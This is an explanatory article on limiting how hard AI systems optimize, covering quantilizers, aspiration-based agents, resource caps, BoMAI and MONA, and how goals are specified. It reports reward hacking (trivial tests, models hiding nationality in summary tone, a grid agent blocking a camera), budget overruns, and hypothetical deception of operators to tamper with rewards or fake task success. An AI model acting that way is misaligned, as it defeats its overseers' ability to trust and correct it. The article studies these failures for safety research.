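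In the remaining game, the models divided ten units per step between two goals. Each goal's score grew with the logarithm of its total, so returns diminished but had no ceiling, and the game tested balance rather than finishing. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first goal from step 11 onward and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint in the instructions that balance was necessary improved the results, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into a single goal from step 6.

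It is hard to say how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples and raw logs but no overall failure rates. Their February 2026 revision still covers only the same two models, both from 2024 and far weaker than current ones. The contrast between one quantity and two is probably the most useful result for task-limited systems, because real orders nearly always come with a second objective, as when Mickey wants a full cauldron and also a dry floor.

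During a long job, a model can also drift from its goal, including any conditions for when to stop. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, describes simulations of up to about 140,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in which agents first pursued an instrumental goal. The longer they pursued it, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from those in their original instructions.

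Other models stop too soon. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite loops in programs to make them run faster, and told it to issue a stop command when it saw no more promising changes. This task is close to that of Mickey's maximizing broom, because a slightly faster program may always be possible. Yet the model often stopped early, either after one large gain, apparently to avoid spoiling it, or after several failed attempts. To counter this, the researchers urged it to keep going and restarted the job from scratch several times.

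## Limiting how hard the system optimizes

The maximizing broom can always find another way to make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. It lacks what Taylor and colleagues called "mild optimization" in MIRI's 2016 agenda, which means pursuing a goal until it is pretty well achieved and then no longer searching for better ways to achieve it. They point out that many existing systems are mild only because they aren't capable of more. Game programmers deliberately get the same effect by limiting how far ahead a chess program searches, so that people can enjoy playing it. Both cases depend on the system being weak. Taylor and colleagues couldn't simply penalize excessive optimization in a very capable system, because nobody had a good way to measure it.

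Mild optimization differs from low impact because a low-impact agent can still optimize hard. An agent told to paint one car and change as little else as possible can put all its effort into minimizing the other changes. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system with a penalty on side effects that spends all its resources on keeping bystanders from noticing it. A mild optimizer would reduce its side effects to a reasonable level and then stop trying to reduce them further.

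MIRI's researchers wanted a solution to meet two conditions. It has to capture what people mean by "not trying so hard", which includes not searching for every loophole in an impact penalty. The agent must also not approve of building, or becoming, something that tries harder. A satisficer fails the second condition because a maximizer would also meet its threshold, so it can approve of building one.

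### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the best-known attempt, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It needs a utility function U, a fraction q, and a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability. For example, γ might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer then chooses as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities under γ add up to q. If the last one would overshoot, it keeps only the part it needs.
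3. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from γ. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to the actions γ allows. The table gives invented numbers for an order to paint one car pink.

| Plan | Expected utility | Probability under γ | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
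| Seize a paint factory to be sure of the supply | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Use a spray booth and inspect twice | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Use a spray booth and inspect once | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.69999 | 0 |
| Paint by hand | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do a bad job | 0.1 | 0.269999 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer almost always uses a spray booth. It can still seize the factory, but at most ten times as often as someone sampling from γ would.

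That factor of ten is the basis of Taylor's guarantee. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The sampling rule never raises a probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be whatever harm an action does that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then

E[c | Q] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = E[c | γ] / q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution γ. Suppose one in a million actions sampled from γ leads to disaster and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance of causing a disaster is then at most 1 in 10,000 per choice. Its designers don't have to identify the disasters in advance, as long as they are right that sampling from γ is fairly safe.

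Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee if the designers know only a limit on the average harm under γ. Carey (2019) restates the proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to γ. The best defense is therefore to favor good actions without raising the probability of any action by more than a fixed factor, as a quantilizer does.

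### Hard tasks and long tasks

The guarantee becomes useless when the task is hard enough. Suppose the operators want a machine nobody knows how to build, and only one in a billion proposals drawn from γ would work. To have a good chance of success, they need a q of about one in a billion. If disasters still make up one in a million of the proposals, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1,000, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

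The quantilizer may also be truly dangerous here. If the disastrous proposals would also get the machine built, they outnumber the safe working ones by about 1,000 to 1, and they could easily fill the top billionth of the ranking. In general, if disasters have probability p under γ, the bound is p/q. It helps only when q is much larger than p, so workable plans have to be much more common than disasters. That is a severe restriction for a task-directed AGI, because people want one largely for jobs that human plans would almost never accomplish. (The strawberry task, which a later section covers, is one of these.)

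Breaking a hard job into easy steps doesn't avoid this problem. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1, every step can make a harmful choice ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, which is no better than quantilizing once with q = 10⁻¹⁰. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans and keep the original bound, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations it might face. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction*, from a project on a rival design, describes this as impractical in complex environments.

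Risk also adds up across unconnected jobs. If each job carries the full one-in-10,000 risk, 10,000 independent jobs have about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) chooses only once, so the risk doesn't compound. It wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those where it saw a high reward, goes there and stays. If only a small fraction of states show misleading rewards, and good states far outnumber them, its average loss is close to zero. This suits a small simulated world, but in the real world some of the states it visited would be disasters.

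### The base distribution

Most of a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution, γ. Turner and Tadepalli count quantilizers as "retargetable" decision rules when γ is uniform, giving every outcome the same probability. Random choice alone therefore does not remove the tendency to keep options open. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good base distribution to a big heap of apples with a single rotten one, where a random pick is almost certainly fine even though nobody has checked each apple.

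It is much less clear where to get such a distribution of actions. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem. A random action from the top 1 percent should probably solve the task, and a random action from the whole distribution should be safe. Human behavior is the obvious candidate, but people rarely do the kind of thing a task-directed AGI is meant to do. *Embedded Agency* adds that the designers must estimate the average harm and choose how much risk to accept. A smaller q seems to improve performance, so they may keep lowering it until the system suddenly fails.

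The guarantee also assumes that actions have no large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the actions in γ secretly save 1,000 people, the other half secretly kill 1,000 people, and the harmful half scores slightly better on U. The average hidden effect under γ is zero, so γ looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would pick only harmful actions. Carey finds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better one. If neither has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. Hidden benefits may be limited in small, contained tasks, but a large project could have enormous long-run effects, good or bad.

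A good γ should also help with self-modification. MIRI argues that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer will rarely choose an action that is bizarre by the standards of γ. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both claims can be true, depending on how often γ includes such actions. For example, software engineers routinely train systems to maximize a score, so doing this would be ordinary for a quantilizer that writes software and uses those engineers' habits as its base distribution.

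### A test on three games

Taylor and colleagues had suggested testing mild optimization in video games with exploitable bugs, to see which designs score well without using the bugs. Carey ran a similar test, comparing quantilizers with an agent that imitated human players and an agent trained to maximize a misleading score. In *Video Pinball*, a player can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The misleading score counted those points, while the true score subtracted a penalty for the trick. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the misleading score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizing agent leaned until it fell over.

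The maximizing agent exploited the misleading score in all three games and did badly on the true score. The quantilizers beat it in every game. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in *Video Pinball* and in the third game, driving a car up a hill. These results only partly support the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

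In theory, *Video Pinball* should have been the best case, since it is the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only samples from its base distribution, so it can only approximate the choice rule. Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results. He had 3,835 recorded attempts at hopping but only 380 games of pinball, so the top 1 percent of the pinball games was about four.

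How to train a quantilizer on a larger scale is an open problem, according to a proponent of risk-averse AI who commented on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

### Best-of-n sampling and learned rewards

Language model developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer, called best-of-n sampling. A model produces n answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample. So best-of-n sampling makes any answer, or any type of disastrous answer, at most n times as likely, just as a quantilizer makes it at most 1/q times as likely.

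A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, calls best-of-n simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. The difference is small. A 0.01-quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution on average, while the best of 100 samples is at about the 99th. Both methods make any given action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Best-of-n is easier to use in practice because it needs only samples, so no one has to work out where the top 1 percent begins.

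The same commenter also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / γ(a)),

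where π is the new model and γ the old one. This resembles quantilizing, but it limits an average, and the average can stay small while one rare outcome becomes far more likely. Take a disaster with a probability of one in a million. Raising it to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase, costs a KL divergence of only about 0.08 if nothing else changes. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 when no two answers tie, yet it can't make anything more than 100 times as likely. A KL penalty therefore provides much weaker protection against rare disasters that happen to score well. Carey makes a related point about methods that choose a single action by adding an imitation score to a reward. When the range of actions is continuous, their losses have no limit.

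The scores themselves also go wrong under pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept going up, but the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted the large model's score with

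R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, and sampling more answers beyond that point makes the chosen one worse on average. This is compatible with the n-fold limit, which keeps rare disasters rare but doesn't prevent a gradual decline in quality. Stopping early is worthwhile for ordinary reasons, then, even when nobody expects a catastrophe.

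### Aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer still has a utility function and favors higher scores. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, aims to design agents without utility functions. Its agents receive an "aspiration", a range of acceptable results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An eleventh apple would put the agent outside the range rather than improve the result.

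*Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* imagines an AI butler shopping for apples. Suppose its order is to bring home ten apples on average, and it can go to one of two markets. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. The butler uses its model of the world to calculate which averages it could still achieve at each market. They are 12 to 20 apples at the large market and 0 to 8 at the small one.
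2. It picks a market freely, perhaps because that market seems safer. Say it picks the large one.
3. Ten is out of reach there, so it takes the nearest achievable average, 12. It then finds an option that errs the other way, which is the small market with an average of 8.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with a probability of one-half each, so that the overall average is ten.
5. It goes to the chosen market with 12 or 8 as its new target, and repeats the process for its next decision.

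Orders with several quantities need more geometry but follow the same pattern. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any achievable aspiration on average, and that the calculation stays manageable as the environment grows. They assume a finite environment in which no situation recurs and the agent knows all the probabilities. They also ran numerical tests on small random environments, but these measured how quickly one part of the algorithm runs, so they provide no evidence that the agents behave more safely.

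The guarantee covers averages, which may not be what the operator cares about. The butler in the example never aims for ten apples on any single trip. Mickey would be similarly unhappy with a broom that left the cauldron empty half the time and flooded the workshop the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions with less variable results. An order can also limit the probabilities of particular events, provided the operator thinks to include them. For example, Mickey could require at least a 95 percent chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1 percent chance of a wet floor.

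The agent of Dima and colleagues can find out from its model, before it starts, that an aspiration is impossible to meet, but a system that learns by trial and error may not find out. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner that compares each action's results with a target level, and shows that its exploration never settles if the target is too high. An over-ambitious target could therefore keep a task-limited system working endlessly, which the target was supposed to prevent.

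An agent can usually meet an aspiration in many ways, some of which may be dangerous. Dima and colleagues think choosing at random helps, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, but they don't rely on it. They propose scoring actions for safety and favoring those that resemble familiar behavior or keep the agent out of positions from which it could cause chaos. They advise against maximizing these scores because that would bring back fanatical caution. Instead, they would use the scores only to shift the odds of choosing each action.

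None of this yet meets the second condition for mild optimization. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* acknowledges that an aspiration-based agent might get another agent to do the maximizing, and leaves that problem outside the project's scope. The team also wants engineers to write the decision rule by hand so that they can verify it, which rules out a single large neural network that learns to make its own decisions. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, had tried to build aspirations into standard learning algorithms, including one that uses deep learning. The team later switched to planning with a known model because too many of its difficulties came from the learning algorithms and not from the aspirations.

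## Limits on compute, time, resources and capabilities

An aspiration limits how much of a result a system aims for, but designers can also limit what the system has to work with. For example, Mickey could give the broom one bucket, ten minutes and no money. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) discusses such limits on both material and cognitive powers.

Mickey could impose an external cap with a clock that cuts off the broom's power after ten minutes. A maximizing broom would still prefer eleven minutes because it could use the extra time to make the cauldron fuller, so Mickey would have to block every way around the cap that the broom might find. He wouldn't need these precautions if the broom had no use for an eleventh minute.

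Instrumental convergence makes such a system hard to build. As Yudkowsky notes, the incentive to acquire more resources and thinking power would appear throughout the system, and designers would presumably have to remove it everywhere.

### Searches that never run

Yudkowsky sums up the aim of such limits as "don't run the search". An AI that paints cars is safer if it never looks for ways to seize a paint factory than if it looks and finds none.

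In the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a reader raised the possibility that developers could make their system as safe as they can, accept that some unsolved problem would appear at a higher level of capability, and run the system well below that level. MIRI replied that developers who had to rely heavily on this with their first AGI would probably be in a really bad position. They should want a system that optimizes no harder than it must, but also one that fails safely if it optimizes much harder than they expected. A system that searches for a dangerous plan and fails for lack of hardware doesn't fail safely, because the search will succeed if the developers have underestimated the system.

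MIRI still favored a minimal system. It objected only to making a shortage of hardware the main protection.

### Compute

Developers can cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system or to run it. Whoever controls the chips can enforce either cap fairly easily. But the number of operations is a poor measure of ability, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number.

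Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and related it to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6. A fixed cap therefore buys as much capability each year as a cap six times larger would have bought the year before.

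Suppose developers train a system under a fixed cap and believe its successors would become dangerous only with 1,000 times as much compute. The table shows how long that margin would last if each rate continued. Ho and colleagues give separate estimates for the most capable models and for the models with the best algorithms.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | What the cap is worth after three years | Time until the margin is gone |
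|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Most capable models, low end | 1× | Never |
| 3× | Best algorithms, low end | 27× | 6.3 years |
| 6× | Most capable models, central | 216× | 3.9 years |
| 9× | Best algorithms, central | 729× | 3.1 years |
| 40× | Best algorithms, high end | 64,000× | 1.9 years |
| 50× | Most capable models, high end | 125,000× | 1.8 years |

The range is this wide mainly because Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of Llama models. The highest figures come from Llama 3.1, which they trust less than the others. The other two families give central estimates of 4× and 5× for the most capable models, and at those rates the margin would last between four and five years. At the central rate of 6×, developers would have to divide the cap by six every year to keep its original meaning.

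These estimates cover training compute and reflect the work of the whole research field. A system that was good at AI research might find better algorithms itself and so do more with the same number of operations.

### Time, money and materials

An outside clock can enforce a time limit, but a very fast system can still do a lot before time runs out. The limit also doesn't stop machines or programs that the system has left running, which a later section discusses.

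The operator can limit money with a fixed-balance account and materials with a locked storeroom. Such limits fail when the system uses something they don't cover. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses company data to simulate a warehouse business in which an agent can draw credit. This improves the agent's cash position now but creates repayments later, so a limit on cash alone would not restrict the debt. A real system might also earn money or take over resources that belong to someone else.

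Even a simple budget check can let an agent exceed its limit. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, describes a program that checks an agent's tokens, elapsed time and tool calls before each call to the model and after each tool finishes. It never interrupts a call in progress, so one long call can overshoot the budget. This does little harm in a benchmark, but if an agent could order a million dollars' worth of materials in one call, the check would come after it had spent the money. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. It tries affine types as a remedy. These are a feature of some programming languages that lets a program use a value at most once, so a compiler can reject code that would use the same allowance twice.

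### Do agents keep to a budget they know about?

Researchers have also tested what language-model agents do when they know their budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) kept agents informed of what their tools cost, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent in 32.8 percent of tasks.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) tested two small models, with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters, under limits on steps, tokens or calls to other software. Before extra training, the larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. With a limit of 36 steps, the two models scored only 37 and 19 percent on a measure of success within budget. Training them on task success alone helped somewhat, but compliance with the budget remained weak. Rewards that took the budget into account improved both compliance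 and success, even for budget sizes absent from training.

An agent also has to know roughly what resources a job will take so that it can warn its operator if the budget is too small. Lin and colleagues tested this by letting five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, work without a budget. They then replayed each attempt turn by turn and asked the same model either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four test environments. In attempts that eventually failed, models still rated success as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed attempts while lowering the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

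None of these results shows that an agent was trying to get more than its allotment. Poor planning and optimism are enough to explain them. Low resource use is equally weak evidence of restraint. In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick used almost no tokens or time and met none of its eight objectives, probably because it gave up early.

A limit can change an agent's behavior because the agent knows about it or because it cuts the agent off. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separates these effects in a placebo-controlled experiment on coding agents that keeps the enforced cap fixed and varies only whether the agent knows about it.

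### Fields of competence

Designers might also want a system to be good at some subjects and ignorant of others. They could leave a subject out of its training data, withhold the relevant tools, or train it to refuse certain questions. Yudkowsky warns that this is harder than it looks, because a general intelligence has no separate, handmade modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so nobody can set its ability in each separately. A system that knows enough chemistry to develop a new car paint can probably work out how to make a poison.

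He is also skeptical of proposals to remove an AI's "drive" or "emotion" to make it less ambitious. They assume that ambition is a separate part, which it isn't in an expected-utility maximizer. To know which abilities designers can remove cleanly, they need a good understanding of how the system works inside. (One proposed restriction of this kind, on modeling minds, gets a section of its own.)

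### A horizon of one episode

Designers can also limit how far ahead a system cares about results. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that cares only about its current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator:

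1. At each step, BoMAI shows the operator some text. The operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1.
2. BoMAI chooses the text that it expects to bring the most total reward before the episode ends, according to the model of the world it considers most probable.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.
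4. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it, so it becomes rare over time.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode's rewards are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore wouldn't increase BoMAI's reward. The design combines an external limit, the room, with an agent that has no incentive to break out of it.

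This setup leaves a loophole, because BoMAI might come to believe that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then trick the operator into changing that number after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore have BoMAI favor world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens should take less memory than tracking it, so a small β favors models in which outside events can't affect the reward.

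"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. It also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. Both results require the true description of the world to be among the models BoMAI considers. In practice, BoMAI would have to consider something like every computable world, so nobody could run it.

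The safety result also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events matter needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks generally went with wider networks. A task with two variables had a network 20 units wide, while two tasks with 24 variables had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. But these tasks are unrelated, whereas the assumption compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the rest of the world. Cohen and colleagues claim only to show that researchers can test the assumption. Their journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), revises the weighting of models but relies on the same assumption and evidence.

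The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the arguments for the period before that are informal. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, and it might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat this threat by leaving and doing nothing. The room would be expensive but feasible to build. It would be a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and explosives that destroy everything if either vacuum fails. BoMAI suits tasks that produce a text the operator can judge in one session. It could write instructions for painting cars, but people would have to do the painting.

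### A horizon of one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon further and apply the idea to real language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole episode. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but it has a reason to learn only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

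They compared this with ordinary training in three experiments, using the same rewards for both methods in each:

- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code. The MONA models earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
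- The same type of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality matched the right decision 100 percent of the time and cash flow 70 percent. In five runs of each method, ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
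- In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the approval was less accurate, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well.

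The overseer must judge actions without seeing how they turn out. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed model reached from the summary, and the agent went back to hiding nationality.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that simply contains the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step too small to do unacceptable harm, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system. The method also doesn't remove long-range goals that a model has picked up elsewhere.

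MONA may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could learn something like AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players initially thought was a blunder. A task-directed AGI might need many such moves if its job were to build something nobody knows how to build. An overseer could approve better plans by delegating the judgment to a team of experts or a prediction market, but would then have to trust those predictors. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

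## Specifying which outcomes count as the task being done

A system can stay within its budget and still produce the wrong outcome. Mickey skipped this problem when he ordered the broom to fill the cauldron, because he assumed it knew what a full cauldron was. A real system has to get that concept from somewhere, often from examples that people have labeled, and those labels carry information about the people as well as the cauldron.

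### The strawberry, the observer and the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* considers an order to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of the system's webcam. This is a much easier task than duplicating a strawberry, which a later section covers. To teach the system what the order means, User1 puts various objects on the pedestal while User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each positive label is therefore the end of a causal chain in which the strawberry causes User2 to believe that a strawberry is there, and her belief causes her to press the button.

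The designers want the system to learn about the strawberry, but the same examples could teach it about User2's belief or about the button.

| What happens | Strawberry on the pedestal? | User2 believes there is one? | Button pressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User1 brings a real strawberry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system makes a convincing plastic strawberry | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system builds a small robot that runs over and presses the button | No | No | Yes |

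If all the positive examples look like the first row, they don't favor one concept over the others. The difference between the concepts matters once the system can make its own objects.

Imperfect examples make this problem worse. Suppose that in 1,000 examples User2 mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one five times, and twice slips and hits the button. The strawberry concept then matches 993 labels, the belief concept 998, and the button concept all 1,000. Concepts near the end of the chain match more labels because they reflect everything earlier that affects the label, including mistakes and accidents that concepts near the start miss. A system that chooses a concept only by how well it predicts the labels will therefore choose the button concept, if it understands enough of the chain.

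A preference for simple concepts might lead the system to aim for the strawberry rather than for User2's belief that there is one, since people's beliefs are complicated. But a weak system may favor the strawberry only because it has learned little about User2. Arbital warns that such a system could behave well throughout development and go wrong later, when it has learned some psychology. Experiments wouldn't correct it, because if the system pressed the button itself to find out whether that counts, it would get a positive label. Adding a third person to watch for fakes wouldn't solve the problem, since the system could fool that person too.

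Designers could forbid any concept that refers to User2 or the button, but the system might then learn an extremely complicated concept of a strawberry that amounts to a hidden model of what User2 would accept. Arbital suggests limiting how complicated the concept can become after the system has learned it well, or forcing everything the system learns about User2 into a separate part of its world-model. It offers both as ideas for machine-learning research and doesn't claim that either works.

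### A goal about the world

Taylor and colleagues proposed a way to define a goal by the state of the world instead of by sensor readings. Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food. The method has four steps:

1. The system learns a model of the world that describes every situation as a state s.
2. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches. The state that the system then thinks the world is in becomes the goal state, G.
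3. A function φ (the representation) reduces each state to a short list of numbers.
4. The system scores each state by how close it is to the goal:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖,

where the double bars stand for distance. The score is highest, at 0, when a state has the same representation as G.

Nearly everything depends on the choice of features, φ. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing features that help predict what the system would observe after any possible action.

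This seems to penalize faking the sandwich with a printed picture. Suppose the system holds a realistic picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, puts a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. All the readings match those for a real sandwich. But moving the camera would show that the picture was flat. The real and fake sandwiches lead to different predictions, so φ should distinguish them and the picture should score badly.

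A simulated world is harder to exclude. The system could unplug its camera and scale, then connect itself to a virtual room where a sandwich looks right from every angle. No later observation would reveal the difference, so φ might treat the simulation as equal to G. Building a virtual world takes more work than making a sandwich, but Taylor and colleagues think a system would be more likely to do it if the real task were very difficult.

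They also suggest taking the past into account. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from G. Designers could then require φ to change slowly. If the moment before entry is 10 units from G and φ can change by at most 1 unit per step, the first simulated state must be at least 9 units from G.

The slow-change rule's limit would also apply to a real sandwich, which can arrive in a second. The system might also give up its ways out of the simulation one by one, so that φ drifts toward G without a jump. And φ isn't guaranteed to be mainly about sandwiches. The position of the furniture may be more useful for predicting future observations, in which case the system could get a good score by tidying the room. Taylor and colleagues say their approach still needs to be formalized and studied. They also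 considered earlier proposals in which a system treats its observations as evidence about the right utility function, but designers would still have to specify how to describe the world and which utility functions are plausible at the start.

### Conservative concepts

Even if a goal really is about sandwiches or strawberries, a system that looks for the cheapest or highest-scoring example may produce something bizarre. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to illustrate a possible remedy. A person has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four concepts fit:

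| Concept | How many numbers it includes |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The simplest concept is "all odd numbers", but it includes −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. A bare list of the examples includes nothing new. A conservative concept falls between these two because it is fairly simple and includes as few instances as possible.

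Taylor and colleagues apply the idea to a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. With the simplest boundary between the two groups, the system might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. The narrowest boundary would accept only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, and the system might report that it can't make a screwdriver because it can't copy any of them exactly. People presumably want a fairly average screwdriver.

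The main benefit of a conservative concept is that people don't have to list every danger it should exclude. Suppose a system learns what a burrito is from five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisoned. The simplest concept that fits these examples need not exclude poisoned burritos. People could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but they would need another for ricin, another for radioactive iodine, and so on for every danger they could think of. A conservative concept should exclude all of these because none of the five good burritos contained them.

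A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. Penalizing false positives more heavily affects only mistakes on the training examples, so it can't teach a system about a poison that never appears in them.

The concept must also describe burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. Arbital extends conservatism to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine that assembles burritos. If an unusual step seemed much better, the planner could flag it for a person to check.

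It isn't clear how to build any of this. Taylor and colleagues mention training one network to make objects and a second to distinguish them from real examples, but the second may detect differences that the first can't remove, such as a slightly wrong shade of paint. They are also unsure whether "conservative" describes a single natural kind of concept. A very powerful system might still find a dangerous burrito that fits a narrow concept of one. The method also depends on good examples, which don't exist for a machine that hasn't been built.

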